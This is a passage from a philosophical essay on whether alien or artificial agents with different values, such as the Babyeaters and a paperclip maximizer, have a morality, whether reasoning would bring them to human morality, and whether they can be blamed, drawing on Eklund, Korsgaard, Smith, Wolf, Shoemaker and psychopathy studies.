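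People ought to do what they ought to do, but they also ought\* to do what they ought\* to do, so the first fact doesn't favor "ought" over "ought\*". Likewise, humans have reasons to follow "ought", and the other community has reasons\* to follow "ought\*".

Tristram McPherson's review of Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* illustrates the problem with a character called Bad Guy. When others tell Bad Guy that he ought not to have done something, he correctly answers that he did what he ought\* to have done. He can answer every further criticism the same way, and can criticize his critics in turn. This is puzzling because ought\* has the same role in his community that "ought" has in ours. If his concepts were only the rules of a horrible game he enjoyed, there would be no puzzle, since others could criticize his decision to play. The Babyeaters' word for "good" also seems to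 have the same kind of role as ours, since they use it to guide their sacrifices and to justify punishing parents.

Rival concepts can therefore each have authority for their users, in that each guides its community and neither community is wrong about the facts. Some realists, whom Eklund calls *ardent realists*, want more than this. They think reality itself favors some ways of acting over others. Objective facts about what people ought to do aren't enough for them, because there may be equally objective facts about what people ought\* to do, in the rival sense. Yudkowsky seems content with facts of both kinds, while Chappell's talk of a standard outside ourselves sounds closer to ardent realism.

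Eklund doubts that ardent realists can explain what makes one concept privileged. If "privileged" is itself a normative word, the other community's concepts will be privileged\*. If it is a descriptive word, it is unclear why anyone deciding how to live should care. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) repeats Eklund's example of two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word happens to refer to a more fundamental property, because the foods it likes all contain a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. Similarly, reference magnetism might explain why everyone's "ought" refers to the same property without showing that people should live by it.

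Clarke-Doane concludes that knowing what one ought to do never settles what to do. Someone who knows all about two different oughts still has to decide which to follow, and that decision is not the discovery of another fact. Eklund treats this as a possible explanation of why a question seems to remain once all the facts are known, though he also suspects that there may be no further question.

Ardent realists can avoid this problem if any two concepts with the same normative role must refer to the same property. Eklund finds it mysterious how a concept's role in guiding action could determine which property it refers to. He adds that even if it could, another community's normative concepts might not match ours one for one, and people could still wonder which set of concepts to use. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that ardent realists don't need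 the claim that concepts with the same role share a referent, and that it would not secure their view anyway.

McPherson also complains in his review that Eklund never gives a very full account of normative role. This gap is serious in the case of aliens, because whether the Pebblesorters' "correct" is a rival to "ought", or just the central word of an all-consuming hobby, depends on which parts of the role a concept must have and how closely it must match.

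### The Babyeaters and an agent with different weights

Most of these theories have implications for the Babyeaters and for an agent that has the same values as humans but weights them differently, though they were not designed to decide which alien codes count as moralities.

| What moral words refer to | The Babyeaters' code | A code with different weights |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed standard, the human one | Not a morality, though following it sometimes leads to right acts | Strictly, not a morality either |
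| Whatever standard a group lives by | A different morality | A slightly different morality |
| Truths about well-being and cooperation | A morality in part, with a terrible error | A morality, perhaps as good as the human one |
| One property that all moral speakers share | A mistaken morality, if their "good" is a moral word | A morality; at least one side has the weights wrong |
| Different properties with the same normative role | A rival to morality, perhaps with no exact counterparts | A rival that may rarely conflict with ours |

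The second column of verdicts is more troublesome for Yudkowsky. The earlier agent, which multiplies happiness, knowledge and friendship but raises happiness to the power of 1.1, follows a different function from the human one, so strictly speaking it doesn't care about what is right. But if the option humans consider worse contains twice as much happiness as the other, the agent will choose it only if humans rate the other less than about 7% higher, since 2^0.1 is about 1.07. An agent that raises happiness to the fourth power will choose the happier option unless humans rate the other more than eight (2³) times as high.

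It would be odd to say that the first agent has no morality because of a difference that shows up only in close calls. Many humans probably differ from one another more than this. If each person's "right" refers to exactly their own function, the problem with Bob and Jane recurs, because ordinary people who weigh liberty and welfare differently are then not disagreeing about what is right.

Yudkowsky could avoid this by letting "right" cover a range. One participant in the discussion of alien oughts remarked that there is a human morality in about the sense that there is a human height. Heights vary, but they cluster within limits. An alien whose value weights fell inside the human cluster would then be talking about rightness, and one near the edge would be a borderline case. Another participant thought language was a better comparison, since human languages share many features but differ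 considerably between places. The more human moralities resemble languages, the harder it is to justify counting only human codes as moralities.

If every group's standard is a morality, there is little room for a code to be partly one. On that view, the Babyeaters' code is fully a morality, however little it has in common with ours, just as a stranger's mother is fully a mother. If all moral speakers instead refer to one property, the Babyeaters' "good" presumably either refers to it or doesn't, although a code that does refer to it can be more or less mistaken. Eklund's approach allows for degrees of conflict between concepts. He notes that rival concepts may not be much of a problem if they conflict only in rare and unimportant cases, which fits the agent with the exponent of 1.1 much better than the Babyeaters.

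Only the comparison with counting makes it natural to call a code "partly a morality". A child who skips the number 13 is counting imperfectly, while one who recites numbers at random isn't counting at all. A code that gets cooperation right and the welfare of children horribly wrong could fall between the two. But this holds only if there are truths about well-being and cooperation for a code to approximate, and if those truths deserve to be called morality. A Babyeater would have no evident reason to grant the second condition.

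## Whether reasoning would lead such agents to human morality

A Babyeater who sees no reason to spare the children may be overlooking one. Some philosophers think that acting immorally is irrational, much as contradicting oneself is. If they are right, the same moral requirements apply to every rational agent, whatever it now values, and a partial-overlap agent has made a mistake that better thinking could correct. Others think that reasoning only works out what follows from the values an agent already has. In that case, a Babyeater could reason without error indefinitely and still see nothing wrong with eating children.

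This dispute is about what ideal reasoning would support, not what agents will actually conclude. If an alien thought for a million years without changing its mind, that would not settle the dispute, because the alien might have reasoned badly.

### Korsgaard and the coherent Caligula

Christine Korsgaard tries to derive morality from the structure of agency. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that self-conscious beings can step back from their desires. A hungry dog just eats, but a hungry person can ask whether the hunger is a good reason to eat. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

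1. To answer, the person needs some principle for deciding which desires to act on.
2. These principles come from the ways people think of themselves, for example as a parent, a scientist or a citizen. Korsgaard calls these *practical identities*.
3. A person can give up any one of these identities, but without any identity at all the person would have no reason to do anything. The identities therefore matter because the person is a kind of being that needs reasons. Korsgaard calls this feature "humanity".
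4. So anyone who values anything must value their own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, and cannot have force for one person alone. So anyone who values their own humanity must value everyone else's.

"Humanity" in this sense does not depend on species, so a Babyeater that reflects on its desires has it, and its children would too once they could reflect on theirs.

Korsgaard's later work adds that a being needs a universal principle to act at all. As Leffler (2019) summarizes her view in *New Shmagency Worries*, people must unify themselves in order to act, and they can do this only by following Kant's categorical imperative, without which they are "mere heaps" of impulses.

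The fifth step is probably the weakest. In *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), an essay on Korsgaard's book, Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer. He has his facts right, chooses effective means and would keep this aim however long he reflected on it. He can agree that his victims have excellent reasons to escape and still not care, and it is hard to find a contradiction in that.

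Korsgaard's best answer is that such a person is harder to imagine than it seems. She argues that someone who understands a language can't hear a plea to stop as mere noise, and that even a tormentor hears it as a reason and has to resist it. This may be true of most people, but recognizing that someone else has a reason is different from sharing it. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to castle and still try to prevent it. An alien might have become good at understanding the reasons of others because this helped it to exploit those others.

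Sharon Street thinks a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. She holds that a person's reasons depend on that person's own judgments about reasons, as Sankaran (2014) explains in *Two Essays on Constructivism*. People can still be wrong about their reasons. For example, someone who has conclusive reason to reach a goal also has reason to take a necessary means to it, even if she has never heard of that means. But an agent's mistakes are always mistakes by standards it already accepts. Caligula's reasons to torture also don't weaken anyone else's reasons to stop him.

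On this view, some partial-overlap agents might come closer to human morality by thinking harder. Babyeaters love their children, and they would have reason to stop eating them if their duty to do so depended on a factual error. But the duty is so central to their values that making those values more coherent might strengthen it.

### The shmagency objection

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) argues against *constitutivism*, the attempt to derive norms from what makes something an agent. Anyone playing chess has to try for checkmate, but if the building is about to collapse, knowing the best chess move doesn't help the player decide what to do. The rules of chess matter only to someone with a reason to play, and Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise matter only to someone with a reason to be an agent.

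He imagines a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever feature constitutivists derive their norms from. The shmagent accepts that nobody can be an agent without this feature, and says it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent" (quoted in Ferrero 2009, *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*). To persuade it, constitutivists would need to give it a reason to be an agent, and they can't derive that reason from agency itself.

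Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess because no one can step outside it to ask whether to take part. A person can stop playing chess and then consider whether to start again, but considering whether to be an agent is already an exercise of agency.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) also defends constitutivism but thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. They can't leave it on purpose without first acting, but he thinks this no more makes agency inescapable than having to do something in his office before leaving makes the office inescapable.

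His own answer to Enoch is better. Only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to do anything. A soldier deciding whether to jump on a grenade is an agent deciding whether to stop being one, and the norms of agency can imply that he should jump. A being that can't act for reasons doesn't face such a question. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* likewise argues that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had any reason to be an agent.

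This works well against a human skeptic, but less well against aliens. Leffler imagines Martians, whose behavior comes from ordinary beliefs and desires without universal principles, and Saturnians, who have single mental states that both represent the world and motivate them to act. Both species are intelligent and weigh facts for and against what they might do. They don't count as agents in Korsgaard's sense and may never have been, so they aren't trying to escape agency. Yet they seem to have reasons, and a theory of reasons that leaves theirs out looks incomplete.

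A constitutivist could answer that anything that weighs considerations like this is an agent. But being an agent in that sense doesn't obviously involve caring about anyone else. If an agent is instead a being whose choices are already subject to the categorical imperative, then morality binds every agent, but a Babyeater may not be one. Constitutivists need a single concept of agency that includes aliens and still implies that agents are bound by morality.

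### Smith's ideal agents

Michael Smith has tried twice to show that all fully rational agents would share some basic desires. In his first attempt, *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that a person has reason to do what they would want done if their desires were immune to rational criticism, and that everyone's desires would then converge. The convergence had to include every possible being, because if all actual people merely happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be a lucky accident, and people who wanted something else would have had a different morality.

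In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now says that this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's arguments carefully. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality rests on principles people could agree to. We can't say which of them reasoned ideally without knowing whose starting points were sound. But calling starting points sound because they lead to the truth about what is desirable would be circular, since convergence was meant to establish that there is such a truth. In 1994 Smith blamed the failure to converge on groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he never showed how to identify either without first deciding who was right.

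The same difficulty affects Derek Parfit's prediction, in *On What Matters* (2011), that people would largely agree under ideal conditions and without distorting influences. A human and a Babyeater may each think that evolution has distorted the other's judgment.

Smith's second attempt, in the 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, starts from what a rational agent can do rather than from anyone's moral beliefs. According to Smith, a rational agent can learn what the world is like and satisfy its desires, and an ideal agent does both as well as possible, and not by luck. Suppose such an agent wants to believe that grass is red. Since grass is green, it can't both satisfy this desire and know the color of grass. So an ideal agent needs a stronger desire not to interfere with its own knowledge. Its present self could also ruin its later self's plans or let the abilities its later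 self will need decay, so it must want to help its later self and not interfere with it.

The last step extends this concern to others. Other agents can help or hinder an agent, just as its earlier self can, so it relies least on luck to succeed when everyone around it wants to help and not to interfere. Smith concludes that ideal agents have these desires toward all agents, and sums up the resulting morality as "Help, but Do Not Interfere".

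If the argument works, it applies to aliens too, though the details may vary. For example, there may be nothing wrong with punching a being whose body can't be damaged by fists. The Babyeaters would be making a mistake in eating their children, because the children can talk and plainly want to live. So would the Super Happy People if they altered human minds without consent. But most other differences in values would be like differences in taste in ice cream. An agent that helped others and left them free would not be irrational for having no interest in art or friendship. Smith accepts that this convergence is much more limited than the one he argued for in 1994.

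The step from oneself to others is the hardest to accept. An agent's goodwill toward its later self makes its own success more secure, and so does other people's goodwill toward it. But its goodwill toward other people mainly makes their success more secure. An agent interested only in its own success might prefer to be the one selfish being in a kind world. Smith replies that an agent who relies on dominating others depends on luck, because it might not have been the stronger one. He therefore defines an ideal agent partly as one that lives among other ideal agents. That makes the conclusion follow more easily, but gives a selfish agent more reason to doubt that it should aim for this ideal.

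A paperclip maximizer could also ask why it should care about being an ideal agent if being a worse one would produce more paperclips. Smith thinks the kind "agent" comes with its own standard of better and worse, as "parasite" does. But a tapeworm that is bad at living off its host seems to have no reason to improve. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith against a similar objection from Michael Bukowski, who denies that Smith can show why the desires of ideal agents matter for anyone else's reasons.

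### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit (1984) had earlier argued more directly, in *Reasons and Persons*, that some aims are irrational in themselves. He imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will be as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one to feel it. He has no strange theory about Tuesdays and makes no factual or logical mistake, yet his preference seems irrational. If it is, coherence isn't enough for rationality, and a coherent Caligula might be irrational too.

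Street's reply, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), concerns what she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*, agents with bizarre values who make no mistake by their own standards. She fills in the details of their lives until they no longer seem irrational. On Monday, Parfit's man schedules the operation for the next day. When Tuesday arrives at midnight, he starts to care about his pain and tries to get out of the operation. This conflict with himself may be why he seems irrational.

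Street therefore describes Indy, who stays indifferent to his pain throughout Tuesday. Perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history, his psychology follows a regular cycle, and on Tuesdays he can watch his pain with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals. He is just as calm about Tuesday's pain before and after. It is no longer obvious what he is getting wrong.

Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) gives the best answer to this. Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, which is sensible.

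Chappell then has Indy choose between two kinds of suffering. A machine can give him the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday, or it can give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

Chappell's pure case is a fair test of Parfit's claim, and choosing the worse suffering because of the day's name does seem irrational. Street could still say that it seems irrational only to creatures who care about suffering whatever day it is. Perhaps no argument would move someone who doesn't already share the intuition.

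Even if Parfit is right, his example may not generalize very far. The man in it cares about suffering unless it falls on a Tuesday, though he can't point to anything about Tuesdays that would justify the exception. Parfit also describes someone who cares about people up to a mile away but not about anyone farther away. This person resembles a partial-overlap agent with an unusual scope. A creature that is kind only to its own tribe also limits its concern, but it can at least cite a shared history as a reason.

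An agent that values knowledge but not mercy doesn't draw such a line, because it isn't excluding part of something it otherwise values. Neither does Caligula, who wants everyone else to suffer regardless of the day. The charge of arbitrariness is therefore most promising against differences in scope, and much less promising against an agent that lacks a value altogether.

### Virtues for a form of life

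Philippa Foot, Michael Thompson and Rosalind Hursthouse offer a middle position. They revive Aristotle's idea that a living thing is good when it is a good member of its kind. In Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001), a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, whatever it wants, because the standard comes from how wolves live.

Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) examines the sentences that describe such standards. "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" describes the mayfly's form of life, so it is true even though most mayflies die too young to breed. Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) evaluates members of a social species by whether their traits serve four ends: survival, the continuation of the species, the enjoyments and freedom from pain characteristic of that species, and the good functioning of the group. For humans, who act on what they see as reasons,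 virtues are the character traits that make someone good in this way.

Humans need to be able to trust one another, so honesty and fidelity are human virtues. Another rational species might live differently and need other virtues. A human society can still be wrong about human virtue, because what humans need does not depend on what the society approves of. This view therefore differs from the view that a morality is whatever standard a group lives by.

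The Babyeaters could be wrong about Babyeater virtue too. Eating children may once have kept the tribe from outgrowing its food supply. But about 99 of every 100 Babyeaters die in great pain from the practice, and a species with advanced science could presumably have fewer children instead. A Babyeater reformer could make this argument without mentioning human morality. A defender of the practice might answer that eating children is part of how Babyeaters live. Hursthouse's four ends provide no way to weigh the pain of the young against the honor and unity of the tribe, so the two might not agree.

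John McDowell raised a well-known difficulty for this view in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). A wolf that acquired reason could recognize that wolves need to hunt in packs and still ask why *it* should join in when it could let the others do the work. This is close to Enoch's question about agency. Foot's followers can reply that a reasoning wolf has a new form of life, in which responding well to reasons is part of being a good wolf. But then the wolf can't learn what those reasons are from facts about how wolves have always lived.

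The view also gives little guidance for a being that belongs to no species. A newly built paperclip maximizer, for example, has no natural way of life from which to derive its virtues.

### What social species might have in common

A second middle position is that evolution might produce the moral agreement that pure reasoning does not. On this view, any social species faces similar problems, such as how to share food, whom to trust and how to settle fights without killing each other. If only a few solutions work well, separately evolved species might arrive at a common core of morality.

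This matters for those who think moral truth is independent of what anyone values. *Striking coincidences* (Hopster 2019) discusses Street's puzzle about why human judgments of what is good, which evolution and upbringing produced, would match such truths. Evolution favored ancestors who saw objects accurately, because objects could hurt or feed them, but moral truths that cause nothing could not have helped anyone survive. Street thinks that if evolution could have produced countless other sets of values, believing humans got the right one is like believing you have won a lottery because you bought a ticket.

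Hopster replies that the odds of evolution leading us to the true values depend on which sets of values were really possible. The Babyeaters make the puzzle look worse, because evolution made them equally confident in a different code. If evolution nearly always leads to similar values, the odds are better, but realists would still have to explain why those values are the true ones.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if its intellect became as developed as a human's. If the animal ignored those instincts to follow a fleeting impulse, it would later regret it, because the instincts would outlast the impulse. But he did not think it would acquire human morals. If humans grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females "would, like the worker-bees, think it a sacred duty to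 kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

Later biology helps show how one principle can lead to different behavior. According to W. D. Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. Human full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so selection favors helping a brother or a sister when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Bees inherit their genes differently, and if the queen mated only once, a worker's *r* is 3/4 for a sister and 1/4 for a brother. Selection then favors helping a sister when the benefit is more than 1.33 times the cost, but helping a brother only when it is more than four times the cost. Honeybee queens mate with many males, which makes the average sister less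 closely related. Reasoning bees and reasoning humans could both have a duty to help kin but disagree about when to help a brother.

Agents also benefit from cooperating only when they can help or harm one another. Smith makes a related objection to Gilbert Harman's theory that people have moral obligations only to those with whom they share cooperative intentions. On that theory, powerful, selfish people who don't need anyone's cooperation would have no obligations. The Babyeaters' children are the weak party in a similar case, since they have no power to make the adults bargain with them.

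Among humans, there is good evidence for a common core. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behavior:

- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favors
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
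- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting others' property

Coders read more than 600,000 words that anthropologists had written about the ethics of 60 societies. The societies came from a standard collection of ethnographic records and were chosen to represent distinct cultures around the world. In 961 of the 962 cases where the coders could tell how people judged one of the seven behaviors, people considered it good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in each region of the world.

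Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended this work in *Moral Universals* (2024). They listed words associated with each of the seven behaviors and had a computer search for them in ethnographic accounts of another 196 societies, for a total of 256. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. Counting words is a cruder way to measure approval than reading passages, but the computer's results agreed reasonably well with the earlier hand coding.

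These studies are good evidence that human moral codes have something in common. They provide less evidence about how people weigh the seven behaviors when they conflict, or whom they include in their moral concern. For example, a society can praise loyalty and bravery while it raids its neighbors. The researchers also looked for behaviors they had chosen in advance based on their theory, so the results don't show that human morality consists only of cooperation.

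All 256 societies are human, which limits what the studies can show about other species. Their members share an evolutionary history, a long childhood and much the same emotions, and many of their ancestors traded ideas. We therefore can't use the studies to separate what any social species would need from what humans happen to have inherited. An anthropologist among the Babyeaters would probably record praise for bravery, loyalty and keeping one's word, but would also record a duty to eat children. The human data don't show how often evolution would produce a species like that.

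## What moral agency requires and whether such agents can be blamed

A Babyeater may love the child it eats and hear it scream, and still believe it is doing its duty. Judging its moral code is not enough to decide whether others can rightly blame it, because the Babyeater, like a toddler with a gun, might lack some ability that blame requires.

### What theories of moral agency demand

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, lists eight things philosophers can mean by "moral agent", including having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. A being could satisfy some of these without the rest. Semler imagines TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and interacts with people but whose inner workings nobody understands. We can easily tell whether a new colleague is a moral agent, but intuition may fail with TJ, so we need criteria.

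Many theories draw on four capacities:

1. Acting for reasons. A person who opens a window because the room is hot does this, but a gust of wind that blows it open does not.
2. Recognizing moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone.
3. Being moved by those reasons.
4. Controlling one's conduct in their light, even when tempted to do something else.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) requires that the process behind an agent's behavior respond to reasons. Someone under hypnosis would do the same thing whatever reasons there were, and so isn't responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that agents may miss some reasons as long as the ones they recognize form an understandable pattern. For example, someone who thinks a neighbor's broken wrist is reason enough to cancel dinner should think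 the same about a heart attack. The pattern must include a range of moral reasons, though not necessarily all of them.

The imagined agents differ mainly in the second and third capacities.

| Agent | Acts for reasons | Recognizes moral reasons | Is moved by them | Controls its conduct in their light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes | Only as facts about what moves humans | No | No, though it has great self-control |
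| Pebblesorter | Yes | Perhaps not | Apparently not | No, though it can follow a standard |
| Babyeater | Yes | Many, such as honor and friendship | Yes, by those it recognizes | Yes, often at great cost |
| Agent kind only to its tribe | Yes | Within the tribe | Within the tribe | Within the tribe |
| Agent with human values but different weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, to different degrees | Yes |
| Human psychopath | Yes | Disputed | Weakly at best | Often impulsive |

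"Recognize" is ambiguous here. A paperclip maximizer could predict human moral judgments perfectly without seeing anyone's pain as a reason to do anything, much as an atheist can learn which foods a religion forbids without seeing any reason to avoid them. Much of the dispute about blame concerns which kind of recognition an agent must have to be blameworthy.

An agent can also have these capacities in some areas of life and not in others. One that values loyalty and honesty but not mercy may be fully able to keep a promise, yet unable to see why it should spare an enemy. It seems fair to blame such an agent for treachery but less fair to blame it for ruthlessness, because it can't see the reasons for mercy.

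Semler argues that even the two halves of the usual definition can come apart. A *deontic moral agent* can act wrongly, while a *responsible moral agent* is one whom others can also hold responsible. If a Babyeater were only a deontic agent, it would do wrong by eating a child, but nobody could properly blame it. (Mark Rowlands similarly thinks that some animals act from moral motives without being responsible for what they do.)

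### JoJo and the sanity condition

In a 1987 essay, Susan Wolf describes JoJo, an evil dictator's son who grew up to be the same kind of sadistic tyrant. He imprisons and tortures his subjects, and he is happy with his desire to do so. On some theories, people are responsible for whatever expresses their own deepest values, as JoJo's cruelty plainly does. Wolf thinks it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, because he could not help having the wrong values.

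JoJo isn't *sane* in Wolf's special sense, which she borrows from a legal test for insanity. A sane person knows what she is doing and has at least a minimal ability to tell whether it is right or wrong. JoJo lacks this ability because of his childhood, but the lack itself excuses him. A Babyeater that lacked it because of how its species evolved would have the same excuse.

Whether the Babyeaters lack the moral understanding that Wolf's sanity condition requires depends on what moral words refer to. If there is one standard for everyone, the Babyeaters are missing something important, and the condition may exempt them from blame. If each group has its own standard, the Babyeaters understand theirs very well and so are sane, but by that standard they have done nothing wrong.

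But Wolf's condition is about ability, and the Babyeaters are able to revise their norms. They did so when they began to spare groups that had reasoned badly from too little data. If further thought could lead them to spare children too, today's adults may be more like people who haven't yet thought hard enough than like JoJo.

Many people may not share Wolf's intuition about JoJo. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2010) examined data on what people think of him, and the results didn't seem to support Wolf. This makes JoJo a weaker counterexample to theories based on a person's deepest values. It does less damage to the argument that blaming him is unfair, because that argument could be correct even if most people are willing to blame him.

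### Blame as moral address

Gary Watson reaches a similar conclusion by asking what blame is for. He starts from P. F. Strawson's view that resentment involves a demand for proper regard. Someone who steps on your foot by accident has an *excuse*, because he didn't disregard you. Strawson thinks other people, such as young children and those with no moral sense, are *exempt*, because nobody can reasonably demand this of them. People may still manage, train or restrain those who are exempt, so a human crew could stop the Babyeaters without blaming them.

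Watson argues that a demand makes sense only if the person it is addressed to can understand it. Blame is a way of communicating a moral message, so it is pointless if the other person can't understand that message.

It is hard to say whether a Babyeater can understand blame. It might follow a human's argument against eating children, repeat it accurately to its friends, and remain unmoved. If this counts as understanding, paperclip maximizers can understand blame too. If understanding also requires feeling the force of the argument, the Babyeaters may be exempt from blame, but so may the worst humans. Watson noted the disturbing possibility that extreme evil exempts a person from blame.

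Babyeaters can blame one another. They punish parents who hide a child, and those parents presumably know why. So if moral agency means being able to take part in a community's practices of blame, Babyeaters are moral agents among themselves, and the difficulty arises only when a human tries to take part. But the children are Babyeaters too, and they can talk. An adult who hears a child beg for its life understands what the child wants, even if the adult's moral code gives the plea no weight.

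### Three kinds of responsibility

David Shoemaker thinks we have mixed reactions to such agents because there is more than one kind of responsibility. Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, describes three kinds.

| Kind of responsibility | What others judge | Typical responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration or disdain | Lasting cares and commitments |
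| Answerability | Judgment | Approval or disapproval | The ability to see reasons on both sides of a choice |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude or anger | Empathy |

Empathy here can mean either feeling what someone else feels or coming to see facts about their point of view as possible reasons.

Some people are responsible in one of these ways but not another. Shoemaker suggests that people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum may be answerable but not accountable, because they can compare reasons but have difficulty with empathy. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be accountable but not answerable. It might be unfair to criticize her poor judgment but fair to demand that she feel what she has done. Psychopaths are open to disdain for their cruelty, but Shoemaker thinks they are mostly not answerable or accountable, because they have serious trouble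 seeing other people's interests as reasons.

A Babyeater who sincerely follows its code is responsible in the first sense. Eating the child expresses its deepest commitments, as do its courage and loyalty, so a human might both despise and admire it.

To be answerable, the Babyeater must also be able to see some reason to spare the child. It probably can, since some parents hide their children, and eating a child would hardly be a sacrifice for a parent who saw no reason to keep it alive. Others can therefore ask the Babyeater why it put duty ahead of love, and criticize its answer.

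Whether such a parent is accountable depends on what its love is like. It might grieve only for its own loss, as people do when they give up a treasured possession. But if it feels some of the child's terror and goes ahead anyway, it has the empathy that Shoemaker requires, and anger at it would be fitting.

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), Angela Smith argues, against an earlier version of this theory, that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. We can sensibly ask people to justify anything that reflects their judgments about reasons, which excludes things like their height. On her view, what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability for violating an obligation to someone. This makes it much easier to hold the Babyeaters responsible, because they eat their children for reasons they would no doubt defend.

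### When bad values are the ground for blame

T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert deny that being unable to see moral reasons excuses anyone. On their view, a person has grounds to blame an agent whose action reflects the judgment that the person's suffering doesn't matter, even if no one could have expected the agent to know better.

Talbert's review gives the examples of a devoted Mafioso, a torturer and a slave owner, at whom anger seems fitting even though nobody expects it to get through to them. Shoemaker could answer that such people still have a dormant capacity for empathy, which psychopaths lack. But Talbert points out that people who blame a hardened wrongdoer often have almost no hope of a moral conversation, and that people stay angry at the dead. So at least one kind of anger may simply be a response to unjustifiable cruelty by another intelligent being. In *Judgmental Alternatives,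 Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, Talbert (2018) adds that Shoemaker's competence requirements are less well motivated than he supposes, so they may not separate the three kinds of responsibility.

The slave owner is probably the closest human match to a Babyeater. Both may sincerely follow a code they grew up with, and both codes deny some of their victims' most basic claims. People who think it is right to blame the slave owner need a reason to excuse the Babyeater. One possible reason is that the slave owner could have listened to abolitionists and changed his mind, while the Babyeater may have no way to see its mistake.

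Neil Levy and others object that failing to respect someone is different from *disrespecting* them. Disrespect involves flouting a norm, which requires understanding it. A Babyeater who has never grasped that children have a claim to live can't treat that claim with contempt. Other critics say that unless blame requires this understanding, it is little more than a low opinion of someone.

Both sides could be partly right if there is more than one kind of resentment. Gideon Rosen thinks that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. That thought would be unfair to Babyeaters who could not have known better. But some philosophers think of blame as a form of protest, and we can protest on behalf of the children without thinking that the adults deserve to suffer, as long as the adults knowingly put a custom ahead of the children's lives.

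One objection to the view that bad values are enough for blame is that it may make a paperclip maximizer blameworthy too. If the maximizer kills a man for the iron in his blood, it seems to treat his life as worthless. Scanlon and Talbert could accept that the man has grounds to blame it. Or they could say that a maximizer, unlike a Babyeater, has only goals and plans and makes no judgments about what would justify what.

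### Psychopaths as a human test

Psychopaths are the best human evidence about agents who lack part of morality, but unlike the Babyeaters, who care intensely about their code, they seem not to care about the code they grew up with. They may or may not understand it. If they do, they fit Wolf's and Watson's exemptions less well.

Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) describes a common test called the moral/conventional task. An experimenter asks whether various bad acts would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed them. Children as young as three say talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but hitting is wrong even then.

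In 1995, James Blair gave the task to 10 psychopaths and 10 other offenders. The psychopaths had trouble distinguishing the two kinds of act. They tended to say that all the acts were wrong no matter who allowed them, rather than treating violence as a mere breach of convention. One explanation is that people without empathy don't see a victim's suffering as a reason in itself, so moral rules seem like any other rules to them. Another is that the prisoners condemned everything to make a good impression.

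Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 incarcerated offenders with a version of the task that forced them to choose between the two categories, which makes strategic answers harder. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. However, a person might pass the forced-choice version by knowing which acts society considers immoral, without seeing anything wrong with them himself.

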